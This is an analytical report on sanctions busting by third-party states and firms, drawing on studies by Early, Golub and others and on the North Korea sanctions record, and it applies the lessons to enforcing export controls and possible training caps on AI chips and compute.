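# Sanctions busting by third-party states and firms, and what it means for enforcing limits on AI

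## Third parties, sanctions and limits on AI: the basic terms

Sanctions busting is trade or aid from outsiders that replaces a substantial part of what a country, firm or project loses when other states cut it off. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) defines economic sanctions as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations. A government can order its own companies to stop trading with a target, but it has much less control over foreign companies, which may take over the lost business. Sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia have all run into this problem, as have the US controls since October 2022 on sales of advanced AI chips to China. An international limit on training powerful AI models, which so far exists only in draft, would face it too if some states did not join.

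### Senders, targets and third parties

The sender is the state or coalition that imposes sanctions, export controls or another limit. The target is the state, firm or project that the sender is trying to cut off. A third party is any state or firm that is neither.

*Busted Sanctions* (2015), by the political scientist Bryan Early, recounts an episode from 2012 that illustrates the terms "sender", "target" and "third party". That spring the European Union, working with the United States, cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international transactions. Iran went on selling natural gas to Turkey, took payment in Turkish lira, and used the lira to buy gold, a trade that international sanctions did not then cover. Couriers flew much of the gold to Dubai in their hand luggage, since customs rules in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) let each visitor bring in up to fifty kilograms.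 Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. The senders were the United States and the European Union, and the target was Iran. Turkey and the UAE, both military allies of the United States, were third parties, as were the trading firms that employed the couriers.

Early's definition of sanctions busting, quoted in ACAMS Today, covers third-party states that respond to sanctions by dealing more with the target in ways that reduce the sanctions' effect. Here the term also covers firms, and it applies whether or not the trade is illegal where it happens. The couriers in 2012, for example, complied with UAE law.

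Third parties help targets for different reasons. Hufbauer and colleagues use "black knights" for powerful or wealthy allies of a target whose support can largely offset what the sanctions take away. The term applies regardless of who is in the right, and one of their examples is US and Western European aid to Israel during the Arab League's campaign against it. In this report, a black knight is a state that supports a target for political reasons, usually at some cost to itself, as the Soviet Union did with its aid to Cuba. A profiteer is a firm that deals with a target for money, or a state that shelters such firms. Dubai's role in 2012 fits this definition well. Some states are both black knights and profiteers. By Early's account, China traded profitably with Cuba after the Cold War and also gave it extensive aid.

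Other sources define black knights differently. In a Cato Unbound essay, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies*, Early connects them with foreign assistance in particular. Most older statistical work relied on a single yes-or-no indicator from an earlier edition of Hufbauer's study, which grouped very different kinds of outside help together. Early and Spice (2011) objected to this in *Unmasking the Black Knights* and coded political and commercial helpers separately. Claims about "black knights" in the wider literature may or may not, therefore, include ordinary traders. The difference matters to a sender because a trader will generally stop once the likely penalty exceeds the margin on the deal, whereas a government that already pays to prop up an ally has shown that it will bear a cost.

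Sanctions also differ from export controls, although the same firms often evade both. Sanctions usually aim to change what a target does, while an export control may aim only to keep a particular good out of the target's hands. Hufbauer and colleagues leave most controls on weapons and military equipment out of their 174 cases, but include the Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc because those also sought to damage whole economies. The difference affects how far the research on sanctions applies to AI. Sanctions can fail even when nobody evades them, if the target's government holds out. A control on chips fails when enough chips arrive, whatever the target's government says or does, and the success of a limit on AI training would likewise depend on keeping enough chips out.

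### Who has a duty to enforce a limit

A sender that acts alone can bind the people and companies under its own jurisdiction. Other states have no duty to help it, but they can choose to cooperate and decide how much. Singapore's government has taken this position on the American chip controls. The second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told parliament in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) that Singapore currently has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that he did not want companies to use Singapore as a conduit, and that his government was working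 out a mechanism for the United States to do its own enforcement.

Some governments have passed laws that shield their firms from another country's sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues point to the British Protection of Trading Interests Act as an example. Under such a law, a company may get into trouble at home for complying with the sanctions.

Sanctions generally apply only to firms and citizens operating in the country that imposes them, as Preble and Early (2018) note, but the United States has gone well beyond this and penalised foreign firms. Secondary sanctions are penalties that a sender puts on third parties for dealing with its target. For technology, the US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that may receive US-controlled goods only under a licence, which the department is likely to refuse. Both instruments rely on foreign firms wanting to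 keep buying American goods or using American banks, and neither obliges a foreign government to do anything.

A United Nations Security Council decision to impose sanctions legally binds all UN members, including those with no part in the dispute. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Council call on members to interrupt economic relations with a state, completely or in part. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and in Article 2(5) not to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. Such a decision is hard to get because the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine of its fifteen members must then vote in favour, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. The Charter also binds governments rather than traders,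 so each government has to bind its own traders. Singapore does this through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which its trade ministry says is in line with Security Council measures and the main multilateral control regimes. A government that fails to pass or enforce such a law breaches its obligations, but the breach does not itself stop the trade.

A treaty binds the states that join it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties between states, calls a state outside a treaty a "third State". Article 34, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1980), provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. One commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, notes that the rule is not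 absolute. For example, a treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, but that normally requires widespread practice, and there would be none for a new limit on AI.

A state that stayed out of an AI treaty could therefore, without breaching the treaty, supply a project that it forbids. The treaty's members could respond with export controls and secondary sanctions. They would be a larger sender than one country, but they would still have no legal claim on the outsider's help. They could also go to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

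### One shipment under two laws

Suppose an American company sells a server full of AI chips to a reseller in Southeast Asia, and the reseller sends it on to a customer in China without an American licence. US export rules cover re-export, which is shipment from one foreign country to another, so the resale is an offence under American law wherever it takes place. But the reseller's own country may not restrict exports of that server, in which case the shipment is lawful there if the paperwork is truthful.

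Diversion means moving goods to a buyer or use other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. The false declaration is often what breaks local law. A reseller who falsely promises an American supplier that a server will stay in a local data centre has committed a deception that most countries punish, whatever they think of American policy. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in cases reportedly linked to restricted Nvidia chips (WorldECR, 2025). Singapore was enforcing its own law, though doing so also supported the American control.

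Transshipment, the sending of goods to their final destination through an intermediate country, is lawful in itself and very common. A sale may also be invoiced through a country that the goods never enter. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, attributed 22 per cent of its revenue from chip sales to Singapore, while only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Companies routinely buy through a regional office and have the goods delivered elsewhere, so the gap does not prove smuggling, and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told parliament that the figures were not unusual. The gap does mean that Singapore's customs service had no opportunity to inspect most of the chips sold through companies on its territory.

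### What an AI project needs from outside

A large AI project needs skilled people, data and money, but a sender can most readily cut off its physical inputs. These are specialised chips, in the thousands or tens of thousands, which few countries can make, and a building to house them, with cooling, fast connections between the machines and a great deal of electricity. Instead of acquiring chips and a building, the project can rent remote compute, which is processing power that a customer uses over a network without taking possession of the chips.

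Two units help in judging how much a third party has supplied. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The H100, a 2022 model, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two. This conversion makes it possible to compare shipments of different chips, but it is rough because it ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips.

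FLOP measure an amount of work and H100-equivalents a rate of working, so time connects the two. Take 750 H100s, which is about the capacity at which, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, a new American licence requirement for foreign data centres begins. If they run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their full speed, a plausible figure for a well-run project, the total is

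750 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Seventy-five chips would reach the same total in 1,000 days. Cutting a project's supply of chips by nine-tenths therefore slows it tenfold but does not limit what it can eventually train. To check a limit stated in FLOP, an inspector who counts chips must also know how long they ran.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how visible such a project would be. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that, 750 chips need about one megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building might supply. A hundred thousand chips would need around 140 megawatts, and a site of that size is difficult to hide from the local power company, let alone the host government.

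A third party can therefore serve a sanctioned AI project (one that breaks a limit and has lost its access to the enforcing states) by selling it chips, hosting its own machines, or renting it computing power. A seller has little control over chips after delivery. A third party that hosts machines or rents out computing power keeps the machines within its borders and can switch them off later, so a sender can still press it after the deal is done. But customs officers have nothing to find when computing power is rented, because no goods cross a border to the user. A state that hosts AI computing outside the limits others accept is a compute haven, by analogy with a tax haven.

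### Limits in force and limits in draft

The limits that can be observed today are mostly American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to China. It has revised the rules repeatedly and sometimes loosened them. For example, it has allowed limited sales to China of the H200, a later Nvidia chip, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). For most of this period the controls applied to chips and servers as goods. The Commerce Department did not extend them to remote compute until November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The United States also published a rule that it never enforced and has now rescinded, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have managed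 access to advanced chips country by country, with Singapore and around 150 others in a middle tier.

A training cap, by contrast, would ban everyone it covered, including companies in the states that enforced it, from training AI models using more than a stated number of FLOP. Such caps appear in draft agreements, but no treaty containing one is in force, so there is no record of compliance or evasion.

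The controls on China are meant to serve national advantage and are not an early version of such a cap. The latest rule aims to prevent certain foreign actors from using American-based computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", according to the official wording quoted in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight. The controls do not cap what American companies may train at home, and China never consented to them. Singapore's government has told parliament that it wants companies operating there to have adequate access to AI computing.

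Export controls on chips are still good evidence about leakage. They show which routes chips and rented computing take, what kinds of firm act as intermediaries, and how long a sender needs to close a gap. They are much weaker evidence about whether third parties would undermine a limit that the senders had also accepted for themselves. A reseller who ships chips to China erodes an American lead, which the reseller's government may not care about. A state that helped a project break a training cap would also be endangering its own population, if the cap's supporters are right about the danger. Governments might give that risk great weight, or they might doubt it and help the project for the money.

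## Which states help sanctioned targets, and how much it matters

Political scientists disagree about how much outside help weakens sanctions, and about whether third parties give it mainly for money or for political reasons. Most of their evidence comes from American sanctions on whole countries between 1950 and the early 2000s.

Hufbauer and colleagues expected sanctions to work less well when a "black knight", a state that helps the target, was involved. Their model case was Soviet support for Cuba. They recorded only whether a target received such help, not how much, in which years, or from how many states. A target that received one large loan in the second year of a long embargo would count the same as Cuba, which relied on Soviet support for decades. Most later studies that used this indicator found no sign that such help made sanctions fail, according to *Why Busted Sanctions Lead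 to Broken Sanctions Policies*, the opening part of Early's 2015 book. Nearly every theory of sanctions predicted that it would, yet Early wrote in 2011 that the evidence was "surprisingly weak", in a passage quoted in *Chapter 6 Sanctions Enforcement*.

Either outside help matters less than people assume, or the indicator was too crude to detect its effect. Early took the second view and set out to build a better measure.

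### Counting sanctions busters, 1950–1990

Early (2009), in *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, used trade statistics to identify sanctions busters year by year in 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990. His doctoral thesis, *Trading with Sanctioned States* (2009), contains a very similar analysis of 76 cases and explains the method in full. For each year of each case, the thesis takes the sender and the target and pairs them with every other country in turn, which gives 63,778 observations. A country counts as a sanctions buster in a given year if it meets two conditions:

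- Its imports from the target, or its exports to it, grow at least five percentage points faster than they did on average in the three years before the sanctions. A country that has met this condition continues to meet it for as long as the trade keeps growing.
- It accounts for at least 5 per cent of the target's total trade.

Only 1,495 observations, or 2.3 per cent, meet both criteria. They include expected cases, such as the Soviet Union helping Cuba and South Africa helping Rhodesia, but also Japan helping Cuba, and Belgium and Spain helping Libya.

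Early used this measure to compare two theories. In the realist theory, governments decide whether to help a target based on their security interests. The target's allies and the sender's rivals should bust sanctions, great powers should do so more than small states, and the sender's allies should hold back. In the liberal theory, profit-seeking firms do most of the busting and their governments protect them. These firms should gather in countries with large, open economies and existing links to the target. They should also favour countries allied to the sender, because a sender is reluctant to punish a government whose military cooperation it needs.

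The results mostly favoured the liberal theory. Holding other factors constant, a defence pact with the sender multiplied a country's odds of sanctions busting by 1.39, whereas realists had expected a reduction. A pact with the target multiplied them by 1.50, as both theories predicted. Rivalry with either side and great-power status made no significant difference. The size of a country's economy mattered far more than any alliance, with an increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds by 3.82.

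Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. For a country at the average rate of 2.3 per cent, a pact with the sender raises the chance that it busts sanctions in a given year to about 3.2 per cent, while the larger economy raises it to about 8.4 per cent. The finding about allies, which gave the article its title, is therefore modest, and most of a sender's allies were not busting its sanctions in most years.

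Early's thesis also found that sanctions backed by an international organisation were more likely to produce sanctions busters, with odds 1.88 times as high. Early argues that wide support makes sanctions harsher, which leaves more profit for the few states still willing to trade. A widely supported AI treaty might have the same effect on the states outside it. American sanctions were slightly less likely to produce busters than those of other senders, with odds 0.84 times as high, though this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The older black-knight indicator had suggested the opposite, since 11 of the 12 cases it identified in Early's sample were American.

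### Traders and patrons

Early's 2015 book divides sanctions-busting states into trade-based busters, whose firms sharply increase their business with the target, and aid-based busters, whose governments pay to sustain the target. These types match profiteers and black knights, respectively.

The states that bust American sanctions through trade are typically rich democracies allied to the United States, such as Britain, Canada and Japan. For example, West German and Japanese trade with South Africa rose soon after the American anti-apartheid sanctions of 1985 to 1991 began. British and Italian trade rose a few years later, as German and Japanese trade fell back. All four governments had limited sanctions of their own, so their firms were expanding trade that official policy was meant to discourage. South Africa's government still gave up apartheid, and most accounts give the sanctions some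 of the credit, though sanctions busting may have delayed that outcome.

Governments that bust sanctions by giving aid are much rarer, because aid is expensive. Early argues that a government will do this only if it has a strong political motive and resources to spare, and cannot keep the target going through ordinary trade. The Soviet Union met all three conditions in Cuba. After the United States imposed sanctions in 1960, the Soviet Union began a massive aid programme to replace Cuba's lost trade. Fidel Castro worked hard to win this support and later courted Venezuela, which became Cuba's leading patron under Hugo Chávez. China's more recent mixture of trade and aid fits the theory less well, and Early revised his account to allow for it.

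When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia stopped supporting Cuba, and companies from Europe and North America began doing business there. The US Congress responded with the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which imposed secondary sanctions on foreign firms that invested in Cuba. According to Early's thesis, the backlash in Canada, Mexico and Europe was so strong that the US government waived the measures against firms from allied states. Castro's government survived the loss of Soviet support partly because foreign companies took the Soviet Union's place and the United States found it hard to punish its allies.

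### How much outside help changes the outcome

The book also measures how each kind of help affects sanctions, using 96 American cases from 1950 to 2002. Early gives the size of the effects in his Cato Unbound essay. Success means the target concedes, and giving up means the United States lifts the sanctions without getting what it wanted.

| The target's situation in a given year | Chance that the sanctions succeed | Chance that the United States gives up |
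|---|---|---|
| Support from one trade-based buster | 30% lower | 7% higher |
| Modest rise in foreign aid (about $230 million) | 9% lower | 41% higher |
| Modest fall in foreign aid | 9% higher | 30% lower |

These are relative changes. If sanctions had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, one trade-based buster would reduce it to 3.5 per cent. That loss is substantial, but it cannot explain why sanctions fail so often. About a third of the American efforts in the data succeeded. Even if every one of them had faced a single trade-based buster, removing it would have raised the success rate to about half at most. The publisher's summary of Early's book calls third-party spoilers the primary cause of failure, which is more than these figures support unless most targets had several busters at once.

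The aid figures are only indirect evidence about black knights, the starting point of the debate. Early measured changes in all the official development assistance that a target received, regardless of the donor or motive. This category excludes military aid, and many donors have no interest in defeating the sanctions. The figures are still good evidence that outside money helps a government hold out, mainly by wearing down the sender.

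McLean and Whang, whose study Early discusses, found that sanctions succeeded more often when the target's main existing trading partners cut back their trade with it, but that the arrival of new leading partners made no detectable difference. Early objects that they used a single measure for each episode, although trade can change greatly from year to year. His yearly measure suits the question better, but the size of the effect depends on how one defines a sanctions buster.

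These percentages do not apply directly to AI, because they describe the chance that a government gives in to a demand, not how much computing power reaches a target.

### Whether a sender's allies really bust more

Golub (2020), in *Improving Analyses of Sanctions Busting*, challenges the evidence on who becomes a sanctions buster. Allies tend to trade more with each other even without sanctions, and a country's alliances may also affect its trade with outsiders. To show that an alliance leads to sanctions busting, researchers have to compare its effect on trade in years with and without sanctions. Canada, for example, had a defence pact with the United States long before the American embargo on Cuba. If the pact encouraged busting, its effect on Canada's trade with Cuba should have grown once the embargo began. Early's measure compares each country with its own past, but his analysis of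 the Cold War cases includes only years when sanctions were in force.

Golub made the comparison with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and obstacles such as distance. His version lets the effect of each factor change when sanctions are in force, and it controls for anything permanent about a pair of countries. He fitted it to data for 1950 to 2006, covering 122 episodes of American sanctions, 71 targets and 199 third states. He analysed the Cold War separately from the years after it.

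Several of Early's results did not hold when retested. During the Cold War, American allies were no more inclined than other states to bust American sanctions. A defence pact normally increased trade between the target and its allies, but this increase shrank by about 22 percentage points under sanctions. Trade between democracies also fell when one of them came under sanctions, whereas Early had found that shared democracy encouraged busting.

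The result for American allies appears again after the Cold War. For a country that does 1 per cent of its trade with the target, a defence pact with the United States raised total trade with the target by 24 per cent in normal years and by 42 per cent under sanctions. For a country that does 10 per cent, the increases were 28 and 53 per cent. The effect came from exports to the target, which the pact raised by 17 per cent in normal years and 49 per cent under sanctions for a country at the 1 per cent level. Imports from the target showed no such change.

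Early's 2009 article and Golub's re-examination contradict each other on the Cold War, the only period that the article covers. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Early looked for large trading partners whose business with the target was growing quickly, and included sanctions by other senders, while Golub looked at average changes in trade of any size under American sanctions only. Under a different statistical method, Golub's own result holds for exports but not for total trade, and he acknowledges that trade may lead to alliances as well as result from them. The safest conclusion is that, since the Cold War, American allies have tended to sell more to countries under American sanctions. Sales to the target are also the kind of trade that matters most for a control on chips.

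### The sanctions that nobody imposed

All of these studies examine sanctions that a sender imposed. If senders hold back when they expect a third party to help the target, some of the most serious cases will be missing from the data. Wei's working paper *Opening New Doors* analyses this problem with a game in which the sender decides whether to impose sanctions, the third party decides whether to bust them, and the sender then decides whether to enforce them. Busting by a political rival makes the sanctions less likely to work and gives the rival influence over the target.

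A simplified version with invented numbers shows the consequence. Let *B* be the value of success to the sender, *p* the probability of success, *c* the ordinary cost of sanctions and *g* the cost of a rival's gain in influence. The sender will act only if

*pB* > *c* + *g*.

Suppose that *B* is 100 and *c* is 20, and that busting reduces *p* from 0.4 to 0.25. With no buster, the sender expects to gain 40 at a cost of 20, so it imposes sanctions. If a profiteer busts them, the expected gain falls to 25, which still exceeds the cost. But if the buster is a rival and *g* is 10, the cost rises to 30 and the sender doesn't impose sanctions. Profiteers would then account for most recorded sanctions busting even if black knights were just as willing to help. Similarly, governments that expected a rival to host forbidden AI projects might never agree on a limit, so there would be no evasion to observe.

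Wei illustrates the argument with two decisions by Japan. Japan suspended aid to India after India's 1998 nuclear tests, when China was one of India's harshest critics and unlikely to help it. In 2021 Japan declined to impose sanctions on Myanmar after the military coup, when China looked ready to take Japan's place. The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence, because there are only two cases and the coup differed from the nuclear tests in many other ways. Wei also cites a 2021 survey by Kohno and colleagues, in which the Japanese public was less willing to halt aid when a rival state was ready to supply it.

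Selection can also exaggerate the effect of busting. Traders have more reason to build up a supply route if the sanctions look likely to last, and sanctions that last for years are mostly failures. Some of Early's 30 per cent may therefore reflect traders busting sanctions that would have failed anyway.

### Trade that leaves no record

Official statistics do not capture most smuggling. In Early's thesis, nearby countries were generally more likely to bust sanctions than distant ones, yet countries that bordered the target had only about a quarter of the odds of doing so that other countries had. Early thinks that neighbours do bust sanctions but hide the trade because senders watch them closely. Customs records can't be used to test this, since a neighbour that smuggles looks the same in them as one that complies. His evidence is a case study of the United Arab Emirates' trade with Iran,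 much of which was smuggled. Golub's results have the same weakness, since some of the trade that targets appeared to lose with their allies during the Cold War may have continued unrecorded.

These measures are also too coarse to detect trade in a single restricted product. China's trade in goods is worth roughly $6 trillion a year, so a country would need to account for about $300 billion of it to meet Early's second condition. A country that resold $5 billion worth of AI chips to China could matter a great deal to Chinese AI companies but would not appear in the data.

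### Whether fines reduce the trade

A state that imposes sanctions can try to deter sanctions busting by punishing the firms involved. Early and Peterson (2022), in *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, used data from 2003 to 2015 to examine whether American trade with sanctioned countries was lower after penalties by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that enforces American sanctions. They expected frequent and severe penalties to have a stronger effect, and they expected American firms to take notice when the office punished foreign violators as well as domestic ones. They found that enforcement did reduce American trade with sanctioned countries.

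This is useful evidence that firms within the sender's reach respond to the risk of a fine, but it does not show that the target ends up with less. The study measures only American trade, so it cannot detect a trader in a third country supplying the goods that an American exporter stopped selling after a fine. In that case American trade falls, but the target loses only the extra margin that the trader charges. The study also does not measure whether a fine on one foreign firm deters other foreign firms, which is what a sender facing a compute haven would most need to know. Similar research on other senders would be difficult, because few governments invest much in enforcing their sanctions.

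## North Korea: UN sanctions that member states did not enforce

Every UN member has a legal duty to enforce the sanctions on North Korea, whereas most third parties in those trade studies had no legal duty to help the sender. The Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, and China and Russia voted for all of them. North Korea has still received oil, foreign currency and weapons parts from abroad, and since 2023 it has supplied Russia with ammunition and missiles on a large scale. Its case gives some idea of how much a legal duty adds when third parties are reluctant or unable to enforce a limit.

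### What the resolutions require

The UN Security Council imposed the first sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006 and tightened them as the tests continued. Four resolutions contain most of the relevant duties. The table follows the summary in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), the first report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, eleven governments that now monitor the sanctions.

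| Resolution | What all UN members must do |
|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | Trade no major weapons with North Korea in either direction, give or accept no related training, and keep listed individuals out |
| 1874 (2009) | Buy no arms of any kind from North Korea, and sell it none except small arms and light weapons |
| 2270 (2016) | Sell it no arms at all, and stop banks from keeping correspondent relationships with North Korean banks |
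| 2397 (2017) | Supply no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year between them, and send home North Koreans who earn money abroad |

In a correspondent relationship, one bank makes and receives payments for another. Without one, a North Korean bank can hardly take part in foreign trade. Resolution 2375, adopted in 2017, bans new work permits for North Koreans unless the Council's sanctions committee approves them, and it bars ships from transferring goods to or from North Korean vessels at sea. Resolution 2397 gave governments until December 2019 to send the remaining North Korean workers home, with a few exceptions.

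The cap on refined oil allows North Korea only half a million barrels a year. That is about 80 million litres, or roughly three litres for each of its 26 million people. The country is also allowed to import a larger amount of crude oil and refine it, but petrol and diesel are still scarce enough that anyone who delivers a tanker of either can charge well above the market price.

Each government has to turn these duties into instructions for ports, banks, shipping registers and employers. The UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees the sanctions, told members at a briefing that they were the most comprehensive UN sanctions in force and acknowledged that they "ask a lot from Member States". The committee includes all fifteen Council members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop it from blacklisting a ship or a company.

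### How the Panel of Experts investigated

The Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009, under paragraph 26 of resolution 1874, to find out who was breaking the sanctions. The UN Security Council (2024) cited that paragraph in its last draft to renew the Panel's mandate. The Secretary-General appointed the experts, eight of them in later years, and they worked under the committee's direction. By custom each permanent member of the Council supplied one, so the Panel included a Chinese and a Russian expert.

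The Panel's experts started from a tip, a seizure or a suspicious ship movement. They compared satellite images with the position signals that ships broadcast, looked up the owners of companies, and examined seized cargo when a government let them. Then they wrote to the states and firms involved to ask for an explanation. The Panel published twenty reports between 2010 and 2024, in which it named the parties, gave their replies, and noted who had not replied. It could not search ships, demand bank records or impose fines.

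One of the Panel's best-known cases began in 2013, when Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean freighter returning from Cuba. Inspectors found fighter aircraft and parts of missile systems under a cargo of sugar. Cuba said that the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea was going to repair and return them. The Panel rejected this defence because the embargo covers services such as maintenance as well as sales. In 2014 the committee blacklisted the company that operated the ship. The company's other vessels soon had new names and registered owners, so the Panel had to trace them again.

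The resolutions ask each member state to report to the committee on the steps it has taken to implement them, and the Panel also noted year after year that many had filed nothing. Some had no dealings with North Korea and may have seen no reason to report. But without a report, the committee could not tell whether a country had nothing to declare or had never passed the necessary laws.

### Inability, profit and protection

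The Panel recorded what governments did and how they answered, but it did not sort them by motive. The best clues to a government's motive are how much it could see and whether it acted after the Panel informed it.

Some governments could not have enforced the rules even if they had wanted to. In 2018 the *Yuk Tung*, a tanker that the UN had already blacklisted, took on oil from another ship at sea while displaying the name *Maika* and broadcasting that vessel's identity. The real *Maika* was off West Africa. The Panel reported in March 2019 that the case involved about 57,600 barrels worth $5.7 million, more than a tenth of the annual cap. A shipping register cannot stop a distant ship from impersonating one of its vessels, and banks and insurers that see only the paperwork can do little more. The Panel's recommendations dealt largely with problems of this kind. It asked states in 2020 to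 share lists of suspect tankers, and in 2022 it warned port authorities that North Korea was converting ordinary cargo ships to carry oil.

Governments can much less plausibly claim ignorance about North Korean workers. Foreign workers need visas, permits and housing, so the host government usually knows about them. Yet the Panel stated in March 2024, more than four years after the deadline for sending them home, that over 100,000 were still working in about 40 countries. Employers got disciplined labour at low wages, and most host governments had no quarrel with North Korea. The Panel also reported in 2018 that more than thirty representatives of North Korean banks were still working abroad, although the resolutions required states to expel them.

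Governments that break sanctions for money or convenience can change course when they are publicly named. The Panel found that two North Korean companies had helped build a munitions factory in Namibia. One of them, North Korea's main arms dealer, was already on the UN blacklist. Namibia confirmed the work and announced in 2016 that it would end its contracts with both companies. North Korea had been a cheap and familiar contractor since the years after Namibia's independence, but Namibia did not consider it worth a lasting dispute with the Security Council.

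China and Russia, by contrast, had the means to enforce the sanctions and already knew about the violations. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korea had exceeded the oil cap through transfers at sea, and asked it to order a halt to deliveries for the rest of the year. Russia and China blocked the request, saying they needed more evidence. In later reports, the Panel found that North Korea had broken the cap every year from 2018. China also did little about North Korean coal. According to the Panel's 2020 report, which relied on information from a member state, North Korea shipped 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by transferring it to barges from China. China's government maintains that it carries out the resolutions in full. The barge owners probably acted for money, but China very likely could have stopped them, given its control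 over its own coast.

These causes call for different remedies. A port authority that cannot recognise a converted tanker needs training and information, and a fine would not help it. A government that tolerates a profitable arrangement may give it up for fear of publicity or secondary sanctions. A permanent member of the Security Council that has decided to protect North Korea can ignore publicity and veto any penalty.

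### The end of the Panel

The Panel's mandate lasted a year at a time. On 28 March 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to renew it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the renewal, according to *Russia's Veto* (2024) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The Panel ceased to exist on 30 April.

By then the experts were investigating Russia itself, which had been receiving North Korean weapons since the autumn of 2023. They had described these transfers in their last report. During the Panel's final month, three of them travelled to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. According to press accounts, they identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11 series ballistic missile. The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom called the veto an attempt "to silence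 independent, objective investigations" (*Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024). The timing supports that reading, although Russia had objected to the Panel's work for years.

Russia's veto ended the Panel but left the sanctions binding on every state, with no UN body to investigate who breaks them. The resolutions have no expiry date, so lifting them would take a new Council vote, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The Panel's mandate had an expiry date, so a single permanent member could end it by blocking its renewal. UN sanctions on Iran, by contrast, came back in 2025 under a procedure designed so that no veto could stop it. An agreement on AI would have the same weakness as the North Korean sanctions if its limits were permanent but its inspectors needed unanimous approval every year.

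### What Russia and North Korea exchanged

The best public account of the trade is the first report of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which covers January 2024 to April 2025. Most of its findings come from "an MSMT participating state" that the team does not name, so outsiders cannot check the original intelligence. But several of the most important claims have independent support.

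One government told the team that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related material since September 2023. It estimated that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 49 voyages in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a London research group that works from public data, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The two counts cover slightly different types of ammunition, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. Any such export is illegal for North Korea. North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 200 heavy artillery vehicles. It sent over 11,000 soldiers in late 2024 and perhaps 3,000 more in early 2025. Russia and North Korea confirmed the troop deployment in April 2025.

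Four Russian ships carried much of the cargo. Commercial tracking data contain no record of the usual liability insurance for them, and some sailed for months with their position signals switched off. Missiles and launchers mostly went by rail or on Russian military aircraft. The Russian state conducted this trade using its own transport, so customs officers were not going to intercept it.

In return, Russia gave North Korea several things that the sanctions were meant to deny it:

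- **Weapons and training.** Russia sent short-range air defence systems, jamming equipment and at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its forces trained North Korean soldiers in the use of artillery and drones.
- **Missile data.** According to one participating state, Russia reported back on how North Korea's missiles performed in the war, and their guidance improved as a result.
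- **Oil.** The Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a terminal in Russia's Far East between March and October 2024, and estimated that they collected more than a million barrels.
- **Banking and jobs.** Two blacklisted North Korean banks gained access to rouble accounts at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. North Korea also sought Russian visas for 8,000 workers in 2024.

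Official records now reveal little about how much oil North Korea receives. States had reported deliveries to the committee of about 300,000 barrels, or 60 per cent of the 2024 cap. The tankers at that one terminal took more than three times as much. They averaged around 23,000 barrels a visit, so 22 visits would use up the annual allowance. Researchers could easily count that many ships in satellite images. The sanctions failed here because the state supplying the oil was also responsible for stopping the supply, and nobody could force it to do so.

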